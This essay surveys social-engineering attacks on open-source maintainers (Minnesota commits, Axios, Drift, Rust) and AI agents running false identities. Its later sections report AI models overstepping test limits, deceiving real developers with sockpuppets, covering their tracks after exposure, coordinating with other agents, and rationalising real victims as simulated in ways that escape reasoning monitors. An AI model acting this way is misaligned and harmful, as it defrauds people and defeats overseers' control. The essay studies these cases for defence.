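The researchers had not asked the reviewers for consent. Four other academics raised this in a letter on 1 December 2020 to the organisers of the security conference to which the team had submitted its paper. One of the four argued on LWN that wasted time counts as harm, and that a research group cannot decide for itself whether its experiments on people are ethical. Another commenter thought the outrage was overblown, writing that a bad patch was a trivial nuisance and that comparing it with medical experiments trivialised those experiments. The commenter added that their own employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails.

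The comparison to phishing tests is weaker than it looks. As someone replied, a senior person at the company approves a phishing test, and employees have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their work. Nobody in charge of the kernel had approved the researchers' experiment. The researchers could perhaps have asked a few senior maintainers for permission without telling the reviewers, though that would not have satisfied people who think every participant must consent.

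The researchers withdrew the paper. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota department apologised again for an "inappropriately designed" project. A commenter on LWN noted that the university still denied having done research on human subjects, and that admitting this could have put the project's federal grant at risk.

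The larger row broke out in April 2021 over different patches. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* explained that these came from a separate project to identify bugs that other patches had introduced. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, took them for another test. He announced that he would have to ban contributions from the university and began reverting its earlier work. Machek concluded that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether kernel developers, who were still accusing the university of bad faith on 29 April, owed it an apology.

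Eighty-five developers re-examined the university's past patches to find out what else it might have slipped in. One LWN commenter put the number of patches at about 400 since 2018. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* lists 39 commits that were incorrect and still needed fixing, 25 that later commits had already fixed and 12 that no longer mattered. Kroah-Hartman dropped his plan to revert the commits that reviewers found valid.

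Those figures are more worrying than the experiment. Reviewers stopped a handful of planted bugs but let through at least 64 faulty changes that nobody has shown to be deliberate. Someone with a respectable record could probably get a flaw past the same reviewers and, if caught later, call it a mistake.

### OpenJS: a cold request

On 15 April 2024, 17 days after the XZ Utils disclosure, foundation executives Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024) published *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*. The alert described a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation's Cross Project Council, with different names but overlapping GitHub-associated email addresses. The emails urged the foundation to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", but named none. The sender or senders also wanted to become maintainers of the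 project, despite little earlier involvement in it.

The foundation gave none of them access. It had also noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects it does not host, and it reported its concerns to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Ginn and Arasaratnam did not name any of the projects or say when the emails arrived.

They saw a strong resemblance to the way Jia Tan had positioned themselves at XZ Utils. The next day Jacob Bachmeyer objected on the oss-security mailing list, in the thread Freund had started by disclosing the backdoor. He pointed out that Jia Tan had contributed patches for some time before trying to become a co-maintainer. He thought the OpenJS emails came from ordinary criminals who had seen the technique work and wanted to copy it, but lacked the patience.

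Bachmeyer was right about the missing work, and it is a large difference from XZ Utils. The OpenJS emails gave the foundation only a vague warning to consider. If they resemble anything at XZ Utils, it is the complaints from Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, but Kumar and Ens were pushing for somebody who had already done useful work.

His theory about copycats is less certain. It is true only if the senders read about XZ Utils and wrote to OpenJS within those 17 days. That was plenty of time, but if the emails arrived before the disclosure, the senders can't have got the idea from it.

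A request can also be harmful when the sender has done no earlier work on the project. right9ctrl had done nothing for event-stream and still received publishing rights to a package with two million downloads a week. Emails take little effort to send, so a sender can try one project after another until a message reaches somebody as tired of their package as Tarr was. The different outcome at OpenJS probably had more to do with its having a council to receive the request and security policies to apply to it than with the senders.

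Bachmeyer also called any claim of a vulnerability without specifics a red flag, and thought that anyone making one probably had bad intentions. That goes a little far, because people who find a real flaw often avoid describing it in public, where the description could help an attacker. They will usually share the details privately with someone who can fix it, so a maintainer can ask for them.

### How many attempts there have been

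Nobody can say how often attackers succeed, because nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed. A success rate calculated from the known cases, with XZ Utils and event-stream as successes and the others as failures, would mostly reflect how those cases happened to become public.

The event-stream attack came to light because its code used an outdated function. On 29 October 2018 a developer reported an odd warning in nodemon, a program that relied on the package, and three weeks later another user concluded that an attack was probably the cause. Snyk thought the attack would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time. Tarr suspected that it might never have made the news if he had kept his access, because he would have removed the bad version as soon as someone reported it. Steiner described the F-Droid episode publicly only after the XZ Utils attack made the old argument look sinister.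 The Minnesota researchers exposed their own experiment by writing a paper about it. A commenter on LWN wrote that someone who planted bugs and kept quiet would probably never be noticed.

The true success rate could be higher or lower than the recorded one because some cases are missing from the count. Maintainers have little reason to publish a pushy email they ignored, so a great many failures may be unrecorded, in which case attackers rarely succeed. But some successes may also be missing, since a well-made backdoor may never produce a strange warning or a slow login, and an attacker with commit access may not have used it yet. A commenter on LWN's *A few relevant quotes* (2024) conceded that projects cannot detect somebody who behaves impeccably for years before attacking, and added that background and citizenship checks could not reliably do so either.

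Reviewing old records would be of limited help. A planted flaw can look the same as a careless one, which is why Steiner could not decide what he had found and why Kroah-Hartman mistook honest patches for an attack. Reviewers would also struggle to tell which accounts belong together. The Minnesota review had 85 developers and a university willing to help, but it missed an email address that a visiting student had used to send four patches until the university pointed it out.

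## Deceiving people who already hold authority

Jia Tan spent more than a year doing useful work on XZ Utils to gain commit access. An attacker can skip most of that work by befriending someone who already has the authority they want, then tricking that person into using it or taking over the computer they use it from. In 2026 attackers did this to the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library, and to people working on Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. They also tried it on maintainers of packages for the programming language Rust.

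### Axios: an update during a video call

Axios is an npm package that programs use to send web requests, and 174,000 others depend on it. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, explained in a post-mortem how he lost control of it. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the main parts of the post-mortem on the oss-security mailing list.

About two weeks before the attack, someone contacted Saayman posing as a company's founder, having cloned both the founder's likeness and the company. They invited him to a real workspace on Slack, a team chat service, that carried the company's branding. In its channels they shared LinkedIn posts, which he presumes linked to the real company's account. The workspace also had what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers.

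A careful person might check a new contact by looking at their company and colleagues, or at who else in the field deals with them. The attacker had arranged everything in the workspace, including the evidence that would reassure someone making any of these checks.

The supposed founder then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting, which a group of people seemed to be attending. Saayman saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that lets someone else control the computer.

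Saayman agreed to something that seemed to affect only his own computer. The attacker then used that computer to publish a bad change to Axios in his name, without his approval.

On 30 March 2026 the attacker published plain-crypto-js on npm, a package whose name resembles that of a popular legitimate one. At 00:21 UTC the next day they released Axios 1.14.1. Its source code was identical to the previous version's, but it added plain-crypto-js as a dependency, and that package downloaded a remote access trojan (RAT). At about 01:00 they released a second malicious version, 0.30.4, for projects that use the older line of Axios.

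Users noticed almost at once and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete them. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, had fewer permissions than the hijacked account and so could not lock the attacker out or stop them from undoing repairs. DigitalBrainJS told users about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, according to the post-mortem. The first had been available for just under three hours and the second for a little over two. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, says the danger ended ten minutes after that, at 03:25.

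It is hard to say how many people installed them. Estimates of Axios's weekly downloads range from nearly 100 million (The Hacker News) and more than 100 million (Tafani-Dereeper) to over 300 million (Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*). At 100 million a week, there would be about 1.8 million downloads in an average three hours, but many of those would have been of other versions, because projects often specify an exact version. Tafani-Dereeper found mistakes in the Windows and Linux versions of the RAT that kept them from working as intended.

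### Why two-factor login did not help

Saayman's npm account had two-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. On the day of the attack, he could not explain how anyone had got past it, but guessed that they had used a recovery code.

The RAT is a better explanation. Two-factor login checks people when they log in, and Saayman had already logged in on the computer the attacker controlled. Endor Labs, a software security company, reports that the attacker published version 1.14.1 with a stolen access token, a string of characters that lets a program act for an account without a new login.

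As another safeguard, Axios normally published its 1.x versions through an automated process on GitHub, and npm could verify that a release had come from there. But npm also accepted releases sent directly from the account, so the attacker sent theirs that way. According to Techzine, a contributor pointed out that npm gave projects no option to refuse direct releases, unlike crates.io, the registry for Rust packages.

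Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, said that neither two-factor login nor verified publishing matters once a remote access trojan (RAT) is on the maintainer's machine. He is right about two-factor login but probably too pessimistic about verified publishing. If npm had required it, the attacker would have had to make the change in the project's GitHub repository, where a colleague might have seen it. The attacker, who was already deleting warnings from the maintainer's account, might have managed this too, but with more risk of someone noticing.

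### The maintainers who refused

Several other maintainers in the Node.js world told Socket about similar approaches that had failed. The Hacker News describes two of them in detail.

Pelle Wessman, who maintains the testing tool Mocha, received an invitation to record a podcast. The fake recording site showed a believable error and prompted him to download an app. When he refused, the attackers asked him to run a command. He refused again, and they deleted the conversations.

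Jean Burellier, who works on Node.js itself, joined a fake Teams call in which the attackers tried to get him to install an update. He declined and suggested another time for the call. The attackers then removed him from their Slack workspaces and deleted the messages, whereas a real company would presumably have rescheduled.

Both men protected themselves by refusing to install anything, without having to work out who was on the call. If the caller had been honest, refusing would have done them very little harm. But both men came forward, and maintainers who did install something have less reason to talk about it.

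A week after the Axios attack, *Potential Malicious Campaign Underway Targeting Open Source Developers via Slack* (Robinson, 2026) warned of an active campaign in Slack communities for open-source developers.

News reports blame the Axios attack on UNC1069, a North Korean group, without giving a level of confidence. The Hacker News writes that Saayman confirmed this, but his post-mortem says only that the attack "mimics" a method Google had documented. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes that method as used in a break-in at a financial technology company, which Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated. The malware is better evidence, because anyone can copy a way of running a call. The Hacker News identifies it as WAVESHAPER.V2, and Mandiant had linked an earlier WAVESHAPER program to the same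 kind of attack. The attribution is probably right, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the headlines suggest.

### Drift: six months with a false trading firm

Drift runs on the Solana blockchain and lets people trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no end date. On 1 April 2026 an attacker took about $285 million from it.

Days later Drift published its own account of how the attackers had prepared. In the autumn of 2025, people presenting themselves as a quantitative trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a major cryptocurrency conference. They knew the technical side well and had professional backgrounds that Drift could verify. The two sides set up a group on Telegram, a messaging service, and discussed trading strategies for months.

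In December and January the firm set up a vault, a pool of money that follows a trading strategy, on Drift. It filled in the form describing the strategy, attended working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of its own. Members of the group sought out particular contributors at conferences in several countries and met some of them again in February and March. By then the contributors had known the group for nearly half a year.

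The firm regularly shared links to projects and apps it said it was building, as trading firms usually did. Drift suspects two of these. One contributor may have copied a code repository that was supposedly for the vault's website, and another was persuaded to download a test version of a wallet app. The repository may have used a known flaw in the code editors VS Code and Cursor that let a project run code as soon as someone opened it, without a prompt that the contributor could have refused.

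Drift called these findings preliminary. A few days later, *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026), written for the security company Range, presented the repository's role as settled.

### The approvals that never expired

A five-person Security Council controlled Drift's most powerful settings. At the time of the theft, any two members could approve a change, so the attackers needed two signatures.

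A signed transaction on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds. A Solana feature called the durable nonce replaces the transaction's short-lived marker with a value stored in a separate account. The signature then stays valid until someone changes that value, which is useful for people who sign on an offline computer. But BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that a signer cannot withdraw the approval unless whoever controls the stored value changes it.

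With ordinary transactions, an attacker who deceived a council member would have had to use the signature almost at once, and Drift might have noticed it before the attacker obtained a second. Because these approvals did not expire, the attacker could collect them on different days, keep them hidden and choose when to use them.

On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared, two of them linked to council members. BlockSec takes this to mean that at least two members had already signed something for the attacker.

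Four days later, Drift replaced four of the council's five signers and lowered the threshold from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5, according to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*. Choudhury adds that the change removed a delay, typically 24 to 72 hours, before administrative actions took effect. The change also invalidated the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March, though, a member of the new council was linked to a new durable nonce account, and BlockSec concludes that the attacker had two approvals again.

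The accounts differ on how much the threshold change helped the attacker. BlockSec implies that two signatures were already enough on 23 March. If the threshold was 3-of-5 until the 27th, as Rekt reports, the attacker was one signature short until Drift lowered it to two. Losing the delay probably did more harm, because with a day's wait someone could have noticed the takeover and stopped it.

Choudhury says that a genuine change of member prompted the new council, so the attacker need not have arranged it. The attacker may have heard about the change after months of working with the team. BlockSec suggests that the changeover also helped because signers expect unfamiliar administrative requests at such a time.

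It is still unclear what the signers thought they were approving. Drift, in an early statement quoted by Rekt, blamed "targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation". BlockSec says that the requests misled the signers and that nobody stole their keys. Choudhury thinks the trading firm's software probably gave the attackers the access or information they needed to reach the signing process. In its account, Drift does not say whether the two contributors who received the software were also signers, or that anyone from the trading firm ever asked for a signature. The six months of friendship may have given the attackers only a chance to run a program on somebody's computer, which the Axios attacker got in two weeks.

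### Twelve minutes, or two

The attacker had also been preparing a way to turn control of Drift into money. On 11 March they withdrew 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. They used the ether to create a worthless token, then traded the token between their own wallets until it had a price history of around $1.

On 1 April Drift made a test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later the attacker submitted the stored approvals and became the administrator. They made Drift accept the token as collateral, lifted the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against it. BlockSec counts 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes, while Rekt says the withdrawals ended 128 seconds after the takeover. Either way, the Security Council had almost no time to react. Rekt lists two other Solana services, Jupiter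 Lend and Kamino, that delay such changes by 12 hours.

Estimates of the loss vary. The day after the hack, Garcia (2026) reported $280 million in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*. BlockSec counted $285.28 million reaching the attacker's withdrawal account. *Op risk data*, a survey of business losses, put the loss at $295.7 million, about half of Drift's assets. Part of the gap may come from pricing the stolen coins at different times.

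### Who robbed Drift

TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* called North Korea the likely culprit almost immediately. The company pointed to the use of Tornado Cash, the speed of the laundering and the creation of the token at about 9:30 a.m. Pyongyang time. The time of day is weak evidence, as the arguments over Jia Tan's time zone showed, and other thieves also use Tornado Cash.

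Drift had better grounds when it blamed UNC4736, another North Korean group, with "medium-high" confidence. The Hacker News (2026) reported the confidence as medium. Investigators had traced money used to prepare the theft to the people who robbed Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency company, in October 2024. They also found overlaps between the false identities and earlier North Korean ones. Mandiant was still examining devices and had not yet named anyone.

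*Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* (2026) reports that Drift announced on 3 June that Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group, but to one Mandiant calls UNC6862. The link to North Korea is therefore fairly strong, but it is less certain which North Korean group was responsible.

Drift said the people its contributors met at the conferences were not North Korean. Michael Barnhart, a specialist in North Korean hacking, told The Record that three of those involved had been duped, though one of them seemed "a little bit more malicious". If he is right, some of the people the contributors met may have believed the trading firm was real, so a contributor watching for signs of lying could have found none.

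### Rust: calls, a warning and an unclear result

The Rust campaign is harder to follow because most attempts are not public. One maintainer in Canada published a first-hand account of an attempt in June 2026, *Anatomy of a Failed (Nation-State?) Attack* (2026).

The con began with an email to the maintainer from a supposed investor at a venture capital firm in Singapore. The firm was defunct, which the maintainer did not know. The investor had a dull but believable LinkedIn profile and wanted advice on two companies, both with basic websites. After arranging a time by email, the two spoke on a call. The man had his camera off and said he was travelling.

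Afterwards he sent a code repository as a test, with instructions to run its ordinary checks before submitting the work. Running them would have installed a remote access trojan (RAT). The maintainer was more annoyed than suspicious, but found it odd that the code was in TypeScript and that the task looked like a job interview. They asked the AI model Claude to scan the files quickly, and it found the hidden trojan. The approach had taken about a week and a half.

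The maintainer later listed the signs they had missed. The emails read a little like a language model's output, the LinkedIn profile listed a string of meaningless qualifications, and the investor never sent a calendar invitation. None of these signs would have proved much alone, and the maintainer admitted that they might have fallen for a test written in Rust.

Two months later an attacker did get malicious code into popular Rust packages, publishing bad versions of arrayref and two others from their author's account on 20 August. Goregaokar (2026) reported in *Supply chain attack on arrayref* that the bad versions were online for 86 to 107 minutes. The Rust security team did not think the author was acting maliciously and suspected that someone had compromised the author's computer or credentials. The attacker also withdrew the latest good versions, and Wiz's *Rust Supply Chain Attack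 on arrayref* advises users not to upgrade blindly when a version is withdrawn.

On 17 September the Rust Project warned its members and the owners of popular packages about an ongoing campaign. Harvey (2026), in *Be alert*, described video calls about a job, a project or a contract. During the call, the attackers got the target to run a command or install something, such as a supposedly missing audio component. They had set up new companies with LinkedIn pages that looked legitimate at a glance. Harvey advised maintainers to be wary of approaches from strangers and, if possible, to set up the call themselves on a service they already used.

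That advice would probably have stopped the fake podcast site, but it would not have stopped the repository that arrived by email in June after an uneventful call.

Harvey did not name an attacker or a victim, and did not report that any package had been compromised in this round. The arrayref attack may have started the same way. Zorz (2026) says in *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* that it did, but Goregaokar, writing for the Rust team on the day, did not know how the attacker had got in.

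Arghire (2026), in *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers*, and Wiz both connect the arrayref attack to North Korea. Wiz cites "significant overlap" with earlier campaigns. The September calls are linked to North Korea only by resemblance. Kovacs (2026), in *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls*, notes that the techniques match North Korea's but that it is unclear whether the calls belong to the earlier campaigns. The maintainer approached in June said it was impossible to be sure who was behind it.

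### Fake recruiters

The method resembles that of Contagious Interview, a North Korean group whose members usually pose as recruiters from AI or blockchain companies. They find developers on LinkedIn or job sites, invite them to an interview with a coding exercise, and use the exercise or a staged technical fault to get them to run malicious code. On 18 September authorities in Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany said that the group had infected more than 30,000 devices in over 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026, and had stolen money or login details from more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. The authorities also found that the group shares staff and infrastructure with the North Koreans who apply for remote jobs under false names.

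At that volume, few victims can have received months of personal attention. Most fake interviews are closer to conversational phishing than to a long con. Job seekers have good reason to do what an interviewer asks, and the group can tolerate a high refusal rate because it has many other targets.

### What each campaign cost the attackers

The Drift attackers spent about six months and travelled to conferences in several countries. The Axios attack took about two weeks from the first contact, and the June attempt on the Rust maintainer took even less time. There are no dates for the first contacts in the September campaign.

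The Drift attackers put their $1 million deposit into a vault they had set up, and may have got it back. Even if they lost all of it, it was less than half a percent of what they took. Rekt writes that they funded the whole operation with the 10 ether from Tornado Cash, which cannot be right if they also deposited $1 million, as the same article reports. The Axios attacker needed a Slack workspace and enough people, or convincing imitations of them, to fill a call, while the June attacker needed some websites and one man who kept his camera off.

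Drift's attackers may have invested more because they could steal the money directly and had to deceive at least two signers, but it is less clear that they needed to. If a shared repository or a test app let them in, a shorter acquaintance might have been enough, as it was with Saayman. However, face-to-face meetings make people less suspicious, and trading firms were expected to share software with Drift.

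Of the three, only Drift is clearly a long con. The attackers deliberately built trust with its contributors by working with them for months. Saayman trusted a company whose identity the attacker had copied, so his case is closer to impersonation with two weeks of preparation. The Rust approaches used newly created companies and involved very little shared history.

ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of cryptocurrency crime, calls approaches by email, job advert or video call basic, and told Rekt's readers that anyone who still falls for them in 2026 is "very likely negligent". That seems harsh on a volunteer maintainer, who may receive real job offers and deal with real software faults in the same week. It is a fairer criticism of a company that holds hundreds of millions of dollars and lets two signatures move the money without a delay.

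Taking over an existing maintainer's account is much faster than becoming a maintainer, but the attacker usually gets to use it for less time. Axios users reported the first bad release within an hour, and the Rust team removed the malicious version of arrayref in under two hours, whereas Jia Tan's first backdoored release stayed up for almost five weeks.

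## AI agents that run false identities

Whoever ran Jia Tan handled releases, bug reports and users' questions for most of two years, and the people who robbed Drift kept up a group chat for months. Deceptions this long take up a lot of skilled people's time. But most of the work is writing, and language models write quickly and well. If an AI agent could run a false identity by itself, an attacker could court many gatekeepers in the time it now takes to court one.

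The most careful test of whether an agent can win a stranger's trust comes from research on a type of fraud largely unrelated to software.

### A week of text messages

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends a stranger by text, often over months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. For their USENIX Security conference paper *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

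In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only found and befriended victims, mostly using scripts. Managers took over once a victim trusted the scammer enough to invest. The researchers asked about AI in 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, and every interviewee said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies based on the chat so far. None of the insiders described a scam in which an AI agent did all the befriending. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

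Gressel and colleagues then built the kind of agent that the gangs did not yet have. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. The researchers told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with a person and an AI agent, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had instructions not to reveal that it was an AI.

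Both partners worked from a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, though they kept the conversations platonic. The agent had an invented life story and a summary of each earlier day's chat. It could restart a conversation that had gone quiet, and its software made the messages look like casual texting.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded about ten of the 22 volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded about four (18%). The volunteers also sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages and rated it higher for trust overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear in fewer than one study in a hundred if people trusted both partners equally).

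The comparison somewhat favors the agent. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work, and Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The human partners also recommended a different app from the agent, a puzzle game rather than a productivity app, and used a different pretext. Some volunteers may have decided based on which app they preferred. The group was so small that two or three different decisions would have changed the result considerably.

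Gressel and colleagues argue that university volunteers are harder to fool than the usual victims. That may be true, but these volunteers had agreed to talk to both partners every day, and a request from somebody they had met through a university study probably seemed safe. A stranger who writes to a busy maintainer has neither advantage.

The separate trust scores are more useful here than the total. The agent scored clearly higher on emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It also scored higher on reliability, but that gap could more easily have been chance (p = 0.076). Collin needed someone reliable, and he could check Jia Tan's reliability against the code. The experiment is therefore more relevant to the friendly contacts that came before the requests at Axios and Drift than to how a contributor becomes a maintainer.

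When the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 volunteers answered correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. But guessing would almost never produce such a score, so the conversations must have contained real clues. During the week the agent forgot one volunteer's name and at another point introduced itself a second time, and people accepted its apologies. A few had doubts, mostly because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person.

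One volunteer asked the agent whether it was an AI and believed its denial. The researchers later gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model five such questions, 20 times per question. All the models denied being an AI every time.

Safety filters did no better. The team ran three widely used ones on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and every alarm was false. One filter flagged a joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. The filters screened for harmful messages, and these conversations contained hardly any.

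### A hundred pull requests in two weeks

An open-source contributor needs a track record as well as a pleasant manner, and an AI agent can build that record quickly. In February 2026, an agent using the name Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks, and maintainers merged some of them. Jia Tan, by comparison, had four patches accepted in XZ Utils in the first six months.

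Nobody found anything malicious in Kai Gritun's code, but Socket, the security company that later collected maintainers' accounts of the fake video calls, read the activity as reputation building. That reading is plausible, because maintainers often look at what a stranger has done elsewhere, and merged changes in other people's projects are about the best evidence available. An account with a few dozen merged changes can show them to the next project, even if nobody at the earlier ones remembers it.

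The innocent explanation is that somebody wanted to test an agent or advertise it, and small fixes to many projects were an easy way to do so. The spread of the 103 pull requests over 95 repositories supports this explanation, since at least 87 of those repositories received only one. Someone who wants commit access has to stay with a project until its maintainers depend on them, as Jia Tan did, and would have little reason to attract attention by opening seven pull requests a day.

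The two readings overlap because a reputation works the same way whatever its owner intended. Someone could build up an account as an experiment, then sell it a year later or have it stolen.

Each of Kai Gritun's merged pull requests shows only that a maintainer found one change acceptable, and there is no sign that any of these projects was about to give the agent commit access.

### The July 2026 incident

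Five months later, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a real project, although nobody had asked it to.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven of them could attack computer networks. It gave each agent a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent breaks into a simulated network and retrieves a protected piece of data. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions beyond the test that agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

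In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through a supply-chain attack on an open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created a GitHub account and submitted a pull request containing malicious code. It used a second account to vouch for the change.

A student warned publicly about the pull request, and the maintainer refused to merge it. After the public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also wrote to people directly and sent them files, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run the contents. One member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment.

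The plan resembles the XZ Utils campaign without the long period of building trust. The sockpuppets spoke up for a newcomer whose first notable contribution was the attack, so the maintainer owed the newcomer nothing and lost nothing by refusing. The refusal is encouraging, but like the kernel reviewers' rejection of the Minnesota patches, it shows only that a maintainer can turn down a stranger.

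UK AISI itself did not notice for several days. On 28 July its security team saw unusual traffic leaving a test machine, investigated and found the pull request. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these messages. According to CyberScoop, GPT-5.6 Sol used access tokens that another agent had left behind to try to recover accounts. A false identity can therefore outlast the agent that created it, which a long con would require.

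### What the test conditions explain

UK AISI had made this easier than it would normally be. It wanted to see the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters companies use to block dangerous requests. The public does not get the models in this form.

The instructions were incomplete, and some were wrong. According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. But UK AISI had not told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into thinking it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the challenge.

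An agent will probably try stranger things when a task is impossible than when it is difficult. But the faulty prompts only partly explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

These conditions matter a lot for estimating how often an ordinary agent would do this unprompted, but less for a maintainer worried about attackers, who would tell the agent to deceive people. The incident is fairly strong evidence that a 2026 model can research a target, set up several accounts and use them to support one another without a person directing each step. An attacker using a public model would have to get past the filters that UK AISI turned off.

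### Real people or "personas"

It was unclear at first whether the agent had treated the maintainer as a real person. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's technical paper, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said it was unclear how far the model had recognised that they were real.

In October, the Institute's researchers went back to this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long task regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet connection was real. Then they either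 let the agent continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions, or stopped it and asked about the maintainer.

After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue without asking, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. They then added a section that told it in capital letters not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

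Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent planted as a target because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human developers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on with its task.

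Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They are tentative about the cause because they know little about how Anthropic trained the model and had to rely on its written reasoning and answers. The follow-up trials were also all simulated, so the model was right when it called the maintainer in them simulated. Even so, a simple misunderstanding does not explain why the model kept attacking in situations where, if asked, it would have said that a real person would be hurt.

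Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as the Institute's findings. Anthropic had already found, in a separate incident of its own, that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated.

The maintainer receives the same false messages either way, but the distinction matters to the company that supplies the model, which might hope to catch such a campaign by reading the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the reasoning contained an excuse for each step. If an agent describes a maintainer as part of an exercise, its reasoning will contain no plan to deceive a real maintainer.

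### Trials on simulated projects

One incident cannot show how common the behaviour is, so UK AISI built simulations in which an agent could attack open-source projects without affecting real ones. Other AI models produced everything the agent saw, including the websites and the developers' replies. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way before its release, again with the cyber classifiers switched off.

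On 28 September, the UK AISI published results from simulations testing whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the 90 scenarios used for the main measurements. Most began with a summary of earlier work, as if the agent had been at the task for some time. Astra ran attacks in 29.2% of simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The Institute's summary, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), adds that the rate was higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In the simulations, Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate findings.

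An earlier round of the same testing is more relevant to long cons. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises results from the system card, the document that OpenAI published with the model. Astra sometimes submitted legitimate contributions to build trust before it tried to get malicious code accepted, though nobody had instructed it to do so. Building trust first is what made Jia Tan so hard to refuse, and Mythos 5 skipped that step in July.

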